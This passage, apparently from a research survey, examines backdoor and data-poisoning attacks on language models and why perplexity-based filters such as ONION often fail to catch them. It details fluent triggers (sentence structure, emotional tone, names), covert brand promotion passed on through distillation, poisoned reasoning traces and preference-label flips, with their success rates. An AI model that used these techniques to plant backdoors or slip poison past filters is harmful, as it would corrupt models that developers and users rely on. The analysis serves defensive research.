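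Ranking by loss may fail when the model already knows the attacker's behaviour before fine-tuning. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) used poisoned examples to teach Llama 7B to refuse certain requests. These made up 1% of the 10,000 training examples. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as removing half at random would. The suggested reason is that safety training had already taught the model to refuse, so refusals were easy to learn. However, the model had trained for six epochs, and Wan and colleagues also found that the ranking failed after six epochs, so the choice of checkpoint may partly explain the result.

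*Anti-Backdoor Learning* gives two reasons not to simply discard the examples with the lowest loss. Some poisoned examples can have a high loss even when their average loss is low, and after enough training many clean examples have a low loss too. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also finds some clean examples with losses similar to those of poisoned ones. Its method selects the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of poison, and trains the model to do badly on the other half. This widens the gap in loss before the next round of selection.

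A developer would still need to know which end of the ranking to cut. Removing the examples with low loss at two epochs would have left most of Wan and colleagues' mislabelled poisons in place. Cutting both ends can remove both high-loss and low-loss poisons, but it also discards clean data from both ends.

### Scoring parts of a document separately

A document's average score can hide an odd passage in otherwise normal text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for documents that a model looks up while answering a question. The attacker adds documents to the collection the model searches, not to its training data.

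The method splits a document into two chunks and computes f, the average negative log-probability per word, for each. It then uses two scores:

- PD = f(first chunk) − f(second chunk)
- PM = the larger of f(first chunk) and f(second chunk)

To set the thresholds, Cheng and colleagues scored 1,000 random documents from the collection. They flagged any document whose PD fell in the top or bottom 2.5% of that sample, or whose PM fell in the top 2.5%. PD catches documents with one fluent chunk and one odd chunk, but it can miss documents in which both chunks are odd, because the difference between them may be small. PM is used to catch those.

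Suppose a document has two equally long chunks with f values of 2.3 and 3.9. Their average is 3.1, a perplexity of 22. A clean document with 3.1 in both chunks has the same overall perplexity, so a whole-text filter cannot separate the two. Their PD scores differ, at −1.6 for the first document and 0 for the clean one.

The table lists the detection rate and then the false-positive rate for one attack, PoisonedRAG, on three collections. The windowed filter is an existing method that also scores parts of a text.

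| Collection | Whole text | Windowed | Two chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.3% / 69.7% | 70.8% / 20.4% | 89.3% / 4.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 58.4% / 39.6% | 71.5% / 19.7% | 65.0% / 2.5% |
| HotpotQA | 41.3% / 70.4% | 72.6% / 19.3% | 70.5% / 4.6% |

The two-chunk filter flagged far fewer clean documents, though it missed about a third of the poison on two of the collections. The table probably understates how well the whole-text filter can work, since a better threshold would evidently have improved its results. In another test on MS-MARCO, Cheng and colleagues added whole-text perplexity to a filter that removes documents unusually similar to the question. The detection rate rose from 20.2% to 57.6%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 13.5%.

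The calculation doesn't depend on retrieval, so a developer could apply it to training documents. It should suit a long web page with a passage of gibberish, because splitting the page would make the ordinary text dilute the gibberish less. Two chunks would be too few for pages much longer than the passage.

Results would probably be weaker on other training data. Many clean examples switch partway through, for instance from an English instruction to a block of code, and would have a large PD. A developer would need a separate threshold for each type of data. Half of a 19-word film review is so short that one unusual name could decide its score.

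Fluent poison is a bigger problem, even in retrieval. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a mean perplexity of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1) for poisoned Natural Questions documents and 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1) for clean ones. Text that is so uniformly predictable is unlikely to have one half with unusually high perplexity. Cheng and colleagues detected 95.2% of poisons on Natural Questions after GPT-4 had paraphrased them, but they also used the similarity filter. That filter would not carry over to training data, which has no user question to compare documents with.

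### A limit on any threshold

No choice of threshold can separate scores that overlap. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far two distributions differ. If a histogram puts a share pᵢ of the poisoned examples and a share qᵢ of the clean examples in bin i, then:

TV = ½ × ( |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For any filter that uses only the score:

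detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

This is because each flagged bin adds pᵢ to the detection rate and qᵢ to the false-positive rate, so the gap between the two rates is the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ over the flagged bins. The gap is largest when the filter flags exactly the bins where pᵢ exceeds qᵢ. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the positive and negative differences have totals of equal size. The largest gap is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is TV.

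These invented histograms compare clean data with two kinds of poison:

| Perplexity | Clean | Rare-token poison | Fluent poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 20 to 40 | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| 40 to 80 | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| 80 to 160 | 10% | 35% | 8% |
| Above 160 | 5% | 45% | 2% |

For the rare-token poison, the positive differences are 25 and 40 points, so TV is 0.65. A threshold of 80 reaches the limit, with 80% detection and 15% false positives. The gap between the two rates falls to 40 points at a threshold of 160 (45% and 5%) and to 55 points at a threshold of 40 (95% and 40%).

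For the fluent poison, TV is only 0.10. A threshold of 80 flags 10% of the poison and 15% of the clean data, which is worse than chance. The best filter flags everything below 20, with a detection rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%.

The limit matters most when a filter has to catch nearly all the poison. Cutting 2,500 poisoned documents to 100, for example, requires catching 96% of them. The false-positive rate would then be at least 31% for the rare-token poison and at least 86% for the fluent poison.

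Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the same inequality to software that tries to detect AI-written essays, and adds that the limit holds separately for every subgroup of the clean data. Suppose chat logs make up 10% of a clean dataset and their distribution is within 0.05 of the poison's. A filter that catches 80% of the poison must then flag at least 75% of the chat logs, which is 7.5% of the clean data, even if it flags no other clean examples.

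A large TV does not guarantee that a given filter works. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives a matching limit for AUROC, which cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. Wu and colleagues' input-perplexity ranking had an AUROC of 0.084 on FalseReject. Reversing the ranking gives 0.916, which requires a TV of at least 0.59. The clean and poisoned scores there differ about as much as in the rare-token histogram, but a filter that discards high scores caught none of the poison because the poisoned examples had low scores.

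## Triggers carried by syntax, style or natural phrases

ONION removes a word if the text becomes much more predictable without it. This works when the attacker has added words to an already complete sentence. But a trigger can also be a property of the whole sentence, such as its grammatical structure or tone, in which case no single word is out of place.

An attacker could rewrite the film review "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The trigger is the sentence structure, in which a clause beginning with a word such as "when" or "if" comes before the main clause, separated by a comma. Each word has a role in the sentence, so deleting one usually makes the rest harder to predict. If the perplexity is 60 and deleting "see" raises it to 95 (both numbers are invented), "see" has a suspicion score of −35, and ONION keeps it.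 Deleting a word by mistake would do little to remove the trigger, because the remaining words would still form an opening clause followed by a main clause.

Lowering ONION's threshold does not make it reliable against fluent triggers. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested it on written instructions for robots, 37 of them clean and 148 containing a fluent trigger. At a threshold of zero, ONION removed part of the trigger from four of the 148 (2.7%). At −5, where it also deletes words whose removal makes the text slightly less predictable, it removed part of the trigger from 56.8% but also altered 94.6% of the clean instructions. No threshold removed a whole trigger.

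### Sentence structure as a trigger

Several of ONION's designers also developed the best-known attack of this type, *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021). The attack uses a paraphrasing model to rewrite some training texts with the "when" structure, then gives them the attacker's label. After training on film reviews poisoned this way, BERT gave that label to 98.18% of the test reviews that had the structure and whose correct label was the other one. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.93%, compared with 92.20% for an unpoisoned model.

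The table compares the poisoned film reviews with normal ones. GPT-2 computed the perplexities, and a grammar checker counted the errors.

| Type of review | Mean perplexity | Mean number of grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 224.36 | 3.51 |
| With inserted rare words | 302.28 | 5.26 |
| With an inserted sentence | 249.19 | 3.99 |
| With the syntactic trigger | 186.72 | 3.94 |

On average, the rewritten reviews had lower perplexity than normal ones, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would tend to remove clean reviews first. Part of the difference arose because the attackers dropped paraphrases with very high perplexity.

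ONION had almost no effect on the syntactic trigger. These are the attack success rates on film reviews for BERT tested immediately after poisoning:

| Trigger | Without ONION | With ONION | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 40.30% | 59.70 |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 81.31% | 18.69 |
| Syntactic | 98.18% | 98.02% | 0.16 |

Across three datasets and three victim models, ONION reduced the syntactic trigger's success rate by an average of about 1.2 points. The largest drop was 5.21 points, on news articles. Qi and colleagues ran ONION only on test inputs, but it would probably do no better on training data, because the poisoned sentences there have the same structure.

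People also had trouble spotting the rewritten reviews. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned reviews with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which ones a machine had altered. The annotators' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 9.90 for the syntactic trigger, 72.50 for inserted words and 86.77 for inserted sentences. ONION, by contrast, works better against inserted words than inserted sentences.

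The attack used far more poisoned data than most attackers could plant. The poisoning rate was 20% for BERT tested immediately and 30% for BERT trained further on clean data, or about 1,380 and 2,080 poisoned examples for the 6,920 film reviews. Qi and colleagues chose the rates that gave the highest attack success while lowering accuracy by less than two points, so lower rates might have worked too.

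Later results suggest that they would, at least on larger models. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* tests syntactic triggers as a comparison attack, using 364 poisoned examples, or 1% of an instruction-tuning dataset. The triggers succeeded between 96.8% and 99.8% of the time on four models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Predictable text can be rare in a dataset

The "when" structure is common in English and GPT-2 predicts it easily, but it made up only about 0.01% of the film-review training set, or roughly one sentence. GPT-2's scores reflect its own training data, which is mostly general web text, and not how often a pattern occurs in the dataset under inspection.

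Qi and colleagues chose the structure because it was rare in the training data. Clean reviews with the same structure would weaken the backdoor, as their test of six structures on the film reviews showed. The most common structure, a plain subject and verb phrase, made up 32.16% of the training set. As a trigger it succeeded 88.90% of the time, and the model's clean accuracy was 86.64%. The rarest structure succeeded 96.94% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 90.35%.

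At a 20% poisoning rate, the number of sentences with the "when" structure rises from about one to nearly 1,400. A developer who parsed every sentence and compared the frequency of each structure with a clean reference set would easily notice the change, although each sentence looks normal by itself. The attacker could avoid this by choosing a common structure, but the attack would be somewhat less effective. The change would also be harder to notice at a 1% poisoning rate, or in a dataset where many clean requests already begin with "if" or "when".

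### Emotional tone as a trigger

A tone has no fixed form, so it is harder to count than a sentence structure. Paraesthesia, the main attack in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, uses a language model to rewrite requests in a hostile, cold, excited or humble style without changing the task. The poisoned examples, which made up 1% of the data, pair these requests with the attacker's chosen response or label.

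The researchers set ONION's threshold on clean data, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. The table covers the classification datasets AG News and TREC, and the ranges are for the models Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

| Attack | Trigger | Dataset | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Success before ONION | Success after ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Two out-of-place adverbs | AG News | 50.5% | 5.3% | 56.3–98.4% | 25.8–49.6% |
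| Sleeper | Fixed phrase giving the year | AG News | 5.3% | 5.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Syntactic | Sentence structure | TREC | 2.4% | 5.8% | 97.6–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Paraesthesia | Emotional tone | AG News | 5.7% | 5.3% | 98.3–100% | 98.3–100% |

ONION weakened only CBA, whose trigger words do not fit their sentences. It flagged emotional inputs about as often as clean ones, and inputs with the syntactic trigger less often. The Sleeper phrase gets past the filter, like other inserted sentences.

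A different threshold would not have helped much against Paraesthesia, because the detection AUROC was 57.4% on AG News and 49.5% on TREC (50% is chance). It was somewhat higher on the Alpaca instruction data, at 65.0%, possibly because hostile requests contain more unusual wording. Even there, ONION detected 3.5% of the emotional requests at a false-positive rate of 4.4%, and the attack on Llama 2 still succeeded 99.45% of the time.

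The detection rates for CBA do not quite fit its success rates. On Alpaca, ONION detected 9.67% of CBA's inputs, yet cleaning cut the attack's success on Llama 2 from 89.95% to 11.67%. Altering fewer than a tenth of the inputs could not have lowered success by 78 points, so the cleaning step must have changed more inputs than the detection rate indicates, perhaps because it used a lower threshold. Paraesthesia's results do not have this problem, since both measures show almost no effect.

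The trigger seems to be the tone rather than the capital letters and exclamation marks that often accompany it. The attack still succeeded 93.1% of the time on average after capitals and repeated punctuation were normalised and emoji were removed. Adding those features to neutral requests activated the backdoor 45.3% of the time. A filter for abusive language would catch some hostile requests, but excited and humble styles also succeeded at least 96.5% of the time in a separate test.

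*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports that several style triggers gave text lower perplexity than clean text. In the same tests, perplexity filters could remove most examples whose trigger was an inserted word or sentence.

### Names in translation and summarisation

A trigger can also be a single word that fits the grammar of its sentence. Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, attacked models that translate or summarise text. In the translation data, they replaced pronouns such as "him" with a particular surname. In a sentence like "She thanked Brunson for the lift", the name is unusual, but deleting it leaves the ungrammatical "She thanked for the lift". A rare word therefore need not have a high suspicion score if grammar requires a word there.

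With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the English-to-German model produced the attacker's chosen word for 96.7% of triggered test sentences. Chen and colleagues report that ONION's recall was between 0% and 3.9% across two translation datasets and one summarisation dataset.

These recall figures are weak evidence. The denominator should be the number of triggers present, which doesn't depend on the threshold. But when the threshold rises from 50 to 100, the reported denominator falls from 282 to 165 for English-to-German translation and rises from 94 to 171 for English-to-Czech. Most other studies also use much lower thresholds, between zero and ten, at which ONION might have caught more triggers.

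Counting words across the dataset would probably work better here. A poisoning rate of 0.2% in 4.5 million German sentence pairs is about 9,000 examples, and the surname did not occur in the clean data. Chen and colleagues also tried the ending "son", which several surnames shared, as a trigger. The model then responded to some words ending in "son" that had not appeared in any poisoned example, so a defender would have to count word fragments too.

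### Source code

GPT-2 was trained mainly on prose, so researchers who apply ONION to code usually change the scoring model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses CodeGPT, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 but was trained on source code. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) also uses the much larger CodeLlama and compares two ways of dividing code into the units that ONION deletes.

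Yang and colleagues compared three triggers. The first renames variables, with different names in each program. The second inserts the same dead code, meaning code that never runs, into every poisoned program. The third inserts dead code that varies between programs. If a trigger had ten tokens, they counted how many of the ten tokens that ONION ranked as most suspicious belonged to the trigger.

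In code summarisation, the share with CodeGPT as the scoring model was 41.58% for fixed dead code, 21.33% for varied dead code and 13.22% for renamed variables. Scoring with CodeBERT instead lowered the share for fixed dead code to 29.42% but raised it for renamed variables to 21.56%. In function-name prediction, the share with CodeGPT was only slightly higher for fixed dead code (15.75%) than for renamed variables (13.22%). A scoring model trained on code therefore does not make ONION reliable, even against inserted text.

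The defence can work even when the share is low. Deleting only the most suspicious token blocked nearly every attack that used fixed dead code. For varied dead code in the summarisation task, deleting one token blocked 3.33% of attacks, but deleting five blocked over 95%. Deleting up to five tokens made little difference to attacks that used renamed variables, probably because Yang and colleagues renamed several variables in each program and each name can appear many times, so most of the trigger remains.

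Other tests on code also found ONION weak against natural-looking changes. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) reports that ONION performed poorly against triggers such as renamed variables and removed many clean programs. In the same study, a compiler caught every example with an inserted rare word, because the word stopped the program from compiling. In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025), ONION classified between 41.9% and 54.0% of programs correctly under four attacks.

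One remedy is to combine evidence from many programs. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) computes how much deleting a token changes the perplexity, then adds up the changes for the same token across the dataset. A token that looks only slightly odd in each program can then reach a high total. This should help with fixed dead code, but much less with variable names that differ from program to program.

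### Defences that target the whole sentence

If the trigger is a sentence's structure, a defender can try to change that structure. Qi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on film reviews. Back-translation translates each test review into Chinese and back into English. Syntactic alteration rewrites each review with the most common structure, a subject followed by a verb phrase. The table gives the results for BERT tested immediately after poisoning.

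| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.18% | 90.93% | 92.20% |
| ONION | 98.02% | 89.84% | 91.32% |
| Back-translation | 91.64% | 80.64% | 85.11% |
| Syntactic alteration | 61.97% | 79.28% | 82.02% |

Back-translation lowered accuracy more than it lowered the attack's success, probably because a translation often keeps the order of the clauses. Syntactic alteration weakened the attack more, but it lowered accuracy by 11.65 points. Qi and colleagues considered both defences impractical for this reason.

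Syntactic alteration also depends on the defender guessing a sentence structure that is not the trigger. The most common structure can itself be a trigger, and the defence would then put that trigger into every review.

Rewriting probably reduces accuracy less with current language models, which paraphrase far better than the 2018 system that Qi and colleagues used. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, rewriting 200 emotional requests in a neutral tone reduced the attack's success to 0% and hardly changed the quality of the answers to ordinary requests. This was a control experiment, though, and the researchers knew which property to remove.

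They also tested CleanGen, a defence that needs no knowledge of the trigger. During generation, it compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces tokens that the suspect model favours far more strongly. This cut the success rate of the emotional, syntactic and CBA attacks to 0% on Llama 2. But a developer who already has a clean model trained for the same task may have little need for the suspect one.

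A defender can also keep the structure and change the meaning. In Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, the method works as follows:

1. It keeps the punctuation, the rare words and the function words such as "when" and "if".
2. It replaces the other words with words that the classifier associates with a different label.
3. It repeats the replacement ten times with different random words, and flags the sentence if the classifier confidently keeps its original answer in more than eight of them.

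Filling a clean positive review with negative words should change the classifier's prediction to negative, but if the review has a syntactic trigger, the prediction should stay positive because the classifier is responding to the sentence structure.

Li and colleagues tested this on batches of 100 poisoned and 100 clean sentences. For film reviews with the "when" structure, it detected 96.4% of the poisoned sentences, while ONION detected 2.3%. The reported precision of 87.88% implies a false-positive rate of about 13%. Across all five structures they tried, detection rates on film reviews ranged from 94.3% to 99.4%, and false-positive rates ranged from roughly 7% to 14%. On news articles and encyclopedia entries, the false-positive rate was mostly below 5%.

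The method worked less well against triggers that depend on the choice of words. It detected 47.4% of film reviews with a style trigger and 14.0% of those poisoned by BITE, an attack that spreads many trigger words through the data. Replacing the meaningful words probably destroys part of such a trigger, so the classifier changes its answer as it would for a clean sentence. The style attack was also fairly weak on film reviews, succeeding 65.9% of the time. On news articles, it succeeded 85.6% of the time, and the method detected 78.2% of the poisoned texts.

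Li and colleagues designed the method for test inputs, and it requires the backdoored classifier. A developer could train a classifier on the suspect data and then apply the method to the training examples, but far fewer than half of these examples would be poisoned. If 1% were poisoned, a detection rate of 96.4% and a false-positive rate of 13% would mean that only about 7% of the flagged examples were poisoned.

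## Poisons whose instructions and responses are ordinary prose

A response can be accurate and well written and still do harm through what it recommends. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* describes a model summarising a customer's complaint about a glass that broke. The summary correctly reports that the glass was too thin, then suggests shopping at "Gibble", a fictional company. Nothing in the summary looks like a trigger, and someone who read only the summary would mistake the suggestion for ordinary advice.

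A model learned to do this from 25 poisoned examples out of 10,000. The poisoned responses had to complete the task correctly and advertise Gibble so discreetly that a second language model rated them as hardly biased. After instruction tuning on this data, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and in none of its answers to other tasks.

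The researchers then trained a smaller model on that model's answers, a common technique called distillation. The smaller model promoted Gibble in 76.9% of its summaries, although no attacker had altered its training data. That data included 500 review summaries, and about 350 of them would have contained the advertisement if the first model behaved as it did in testing. The first model wrote both the clean and the biased summaries, so their perplexities would probably be very similar.

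### Why one recommendation barely changes the score

A made-up brand name is improbable, but it raises a response's perplexity only slightly because it is one word among many. Suppose a 50-token summary recommends a famous shop whose name has a probability of 0.1, and the summary's perplexity is 7.5. Replacing the name with one that has a probability of 0.0001 adds 6.9 to the total negative log-probability, or 0.14 per token. The perplexity rises to 8.6, which is still low. An attacker promoting a well-known company would avoid even this small increase.

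Some of the study's other biases can be expressed without any improbable words. The library bias in the table below does require one, because it replaces the real library name "bs4" with the made-up "bs5". The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, trained on the poisoned data, and Qwen2 7B, trained on Gemma's answers, expressed each bias.

| Bias | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting children's poems in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
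| Suggesting a meat dish when summarising recipe reviews | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Writing password code whose random numbers are easy to guess | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Importing an unverified code library | 58.0% | 77.0% |

The poems and meat dishes stand in for political narratives, which the researchers' organisation did not allow them to test. A poem set in Texas or a suggestion to serve chicken with a salad is harmless on its own, and the bias exists only as a pattern across many responses.

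A perplexity filter scores each example separately, so the fiftieth poem set in Texas gets the same score it would get if it were the only one. A developer might notice the pattern by counting where all the poems are set, but would first have to think of checking the settings. The slanted answers about Joe Biden that Yan and colleagues planted are hard to detect for the same reason, since a single critical answer about a politician is unremarkable.

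The password code is different because a single example contains the fault. But the faulty line is valid code, and whether it is dangerous depends on how the program uses the random numbers. Perplexity measures how common such a line is, and programmers write plenty of insecure code.

### Why model-written text scores well

Attackers now usually have a language model write their poisoned examples, and this tends to lower the perplexity. At each position, let q be the probabilities with which a writer chooses the next token, and p the probabilities the scoring model assigns. The writer's expected negative log-probability per token is:

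−Σ q(t) × ln p(t) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the writer's choices, which is higher when the writer varies more. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the writer's habits differ from the scoring model's predictions. It is zero if the scoring model generated the text by sampling from p. Both terms are usually higher for human writers, because they vary more than a model does and their habits differ from its predictions.

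In this invented example, the scoring model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Writer | How often the writer picks each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring model, always picking the likeliest token | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.67 |
| The scoring model, sampling from its own probabilities | 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.45 |
| A group of people | 30%, 30%, 40% | 4.20 |

All three tokens might be perfectly good English. The people score worst only because they often choose a word the model considers unlikely.

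*Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how closely a solution to a maths problem matches a model's own style. It reports that models asked to check solutions were more likely to call a solution wrong as its perplexity rose. A developer who adds a language model as a second reviewer may therefore get another check that favours predictable text.

### Which examples a cutoff removes first

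The Gibble study scored its poisoned responses with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B. Their mean perplexity was 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean responses in the same training set. A filter that discards the highest scores would therefore tend to remove clean responses first, as in this ranking of invented responses with invented scores:

| Response | Perplexity | Poisoned? |
|---|---|---|
| "Meh. Zip gone by wk 2" | 140 | No |
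| "Kestrel feathers, mostly" | 60 | No |
| "Buyer liked the lamp, hated the cord." | 25 | No |
| "The customer enjoyed the book and would recommend it." | 9 | No |
| "The customer found the kettle noisy and may prefer a quieter one from Gibble." | 8 | Yes |

The filter would have to discard all the other responses before it reached the poisoned one. The responses at the top of the ranking contain slang, fragments and unusual nouns, which people use all the time.

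The study reports only the two means, so the actual detection rate is unknown. For a rough estimate, suppose the log perplexities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the medians are 7.8 for poisoned responses and 14.1 for clean ones. A cutoff that flags 5% of the clean responses would then be about 32. It would catch 0.2% of the poisoned ones, so it would probably miss all 25 while discarding about 500 clean examples. A cutoff of 7.8 would catch half of the poisoned responses but discard 88% of the clean data.

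The comparison probably exaggerates how fluent the poison is. Gemma 2 27B, the scoring model, also wrote the poisoned responses, so the KL term was close to zero for them but not for the clean ones. The clean responses came from existing datasets for many tasks, including classification, where an answer may be only a word or two. A fairer test would use a different scoring model and clean summaries of similar length. The gap might then shrink or disappear, but there is no obvious reason to expect the poisoned responses to become less predictable than the clean ones.

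Under the same assumptions, a filter that instead removed responses with perplexity below 5 would catch 19% of the poisoned responses and 2% of the clean ones. However, developers now often use language models to write the responses in their instruction-tuning data. Those clean responses would have low perplexity too, so the filter would mostly detect model-written text.

### Reasoning traces

Improbable content is even easier to hide in longer examples. Developers teach models to reason by fine-tuning them on reasoning traces, which show the steps leading to an answer and can run to thousands of tokens. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the traces. The final answers stayed correct, so checking them would not reveal the poison.

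In one experiment, 10 chemistry reasoning traces in a dataset of 1,000 were altered to mention a fictional textbook. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on this data recommended the book in 79.0% of its answers about chemistry study materials and in none of its answers on other topics. In another experiment, 10 altered chemistry traces affected answers on a different subject, making the model recommend a particular VPN service in 69.0% of its answers about online privacy. Fine-tuning on that dataset also raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 78.0% to 88.2%, which gives a developer a good reason to keep using the data.

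To test perplexity filtering, Chaudhari and colleagues compared 100 poisoned chemistry traces with 100 clean traces on subjects such as physics, mathematics and biology. Their perplexities overlapped heavily. A threshold that flagged 15% of the poisoned traces also flagged 18% of the clean ones. At those rates, filtering a dataset of 10 poisoned and 990 clean traces would catch one or two poisoned traces and discard about 178 clean ones.

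A difference of three percentage points between groups of 100 could easily be due to chance, so the test does not show that the poisoned traces were more fluent. The groups also covered different subjects, which could affect their perplexity. Still, the groups' perplexities overlap heavily, so by the total variation bound described earlier, no other threshold would have worked much better.

Chaudhari and colleagues made two versions of the poison, one that blended the advertisement into the chemistry and one that changed the subject abruptly. Perplexity filtering failed against both. Even an abrupt change raises a trace's perplexity only slightly, because only the first few words after it are surprising. Suppose a 2,000-token trace has a perplexity of 5, and the change of subject adds 5 to the negative log-probability of each of ten tokens. The average negative log-probability rises by only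 0.025, which raises the perplexity to 5.13. Scoring the two halves separately, as Cheng and colleagues do, would probably not help much, because both halves are fluent.

### Repeated text around an odd trigger

Predictable text can also hide a trigger that is not fluent. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* tested two filters on inputs that contain a bracketed greeting as the trigger and repeat the original instruction. The first filter scores the whole input, and the second compares the perplexity with and without the trigger, which is the idea behind ONION. The table gives the mean perplexities.

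| Scoring model | Clean inputs | Poisoned inputs | Poisoned inputs without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 1.53 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.96 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.63 | 1.75 | 1.72 |

The repeated instruction defeats the first filter, as described earlier. Removing the trigger lowers the perplexity by only 0.03 to 0.06, whereas the invented "cf" had a suspicion score of 50.7 in a five-word sentence. At a threshold of zero, ONION might delete parts of the trigger, along with every ordinary word whose removal lowers the perplexity slightly. The greeting also repeats itself, so its individual words could score even lower, as with two trigger words side by side.

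These perplexities are surprisingly low. A value of 1.28 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 78%, far higher than is normal for prose. Perhaps the calculation included fixed template text that appears in every input. If so, that text would have further diluted the trigger's effect on the score, and a filter that scored only the instruction might measure a larger difference.

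### Short answers with a hidden preference

In the attacks described so far, a reader who knew what to look for could find the advertisement or the trigger. Draganov and colleagues tested their word-frequency screen on their own attack, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples contain neither. A model that favours a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, writes short answers to ordinary requests. The answers must not mention the target or express any favourable sentiment that a language-model judge can detect. One poisoned answer explains an API as "A software intermediary."

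Models trained on such answers still learned the preference. When asked to name their favourite religion, leader or country, for example, they often named the target, while models trained on clean short answers almost never did.

The screen flagged 100% of the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones on an older attack that inserts the string "BadMagick". On Phantom Transfer, it flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples. This was barely better than picking examples at random, because it also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset of short answers.

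The table shows the screen's detection rates with each of its two reference datasets and how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the remaining data. The control removes a random 10% of the examples.

| Target | Detection rate, Alpaca reference | Detection rate, clean copy | Attack success, control | Attack success after screening with Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% | 64% | 74% |
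| Ronald Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% | 80% | 86% |
| Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% | 33% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 5.1% | 5.4% | 50% | 54% |

The screen mostly flagged code, unusual formatting and answers that listed book titles, all of which contain words that are rare in the reference data. The drop for Stalin is probably due to variation between training runs, because removing 4% of the examples should not have so large an effect.

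These datasets were 100% poisoned unless the study states otherwise. A filter cannot lower the share of poison in a dataset that contains nothing else, so the detection rates are more informative than the success rates. They suggest that the screen would not help with mixed data either. If half the examples were poisoned, a screen with a 5.1% detection rate and a 3.6% false-positive rate would reduce the share of poison from 50% to 49.6%.

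The attack's success depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned, unlike in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, a 40% share in both cases. An attacker would therefore have to supply much of a large dataset, for instance by publishing one for others to download.

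The experiment tested word frequency, and none of the study's defences used perplexity. A perplexity filter would probably do no better. The clean short answers are as terse as the poisoned ones, so a filter calibrated on longer, ordinary answers might flag many examples from both groups.

Two other results suggest that single examples contain very little evidence of the poison. A classifier trained on labelled samples from these datasets picked the correct class out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the effect also remained after another model paraphrased every answer. GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism 44% of the time and Reagan 60% of the time, so the preference does not depend entirely on the exact words, which are all that a perplexity filter scores.

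### Preference data

Developers also train models on preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor, and others in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

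No published study appears to report a detection rate for a perplexity filter that scores the responses in poisoned preference pairs. How well such a filter would work likely depends on the kind of attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes label-flip attacks, which swap the chosen and rejected responses in existing pairs, from data injection attacks, which add new pairs.

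A label flip changes no text. Let P_c be the perplexity of the chosen response and P_r that of the rejected one. A simple filter discards a pair if either response is too improbable, so it keeps the pair when:

max(P_c, P_r) ≤ threshold

Swapping the two responses leaves the maximum unchanged, so this filter cannot detect a flip. *P²-DPO* (2026) applies such a rule to 5,733 self-generated pairs, but to control their quality rather than to find poison.

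The difference ln P_c − ln P_r is more useful, because a flip reverses its sign. Suppose people choose the response with the lower perplexity in 60% of clean pairs. A filter that flags every pair whose chosen response has the higher perplexity would catch 60% of randomly flipped pairs, but also 40% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 75,000 pairs with 0.3% flipped, the filter would catch 135 of the 225 flips and discard nearly 30,000 clean pairs.

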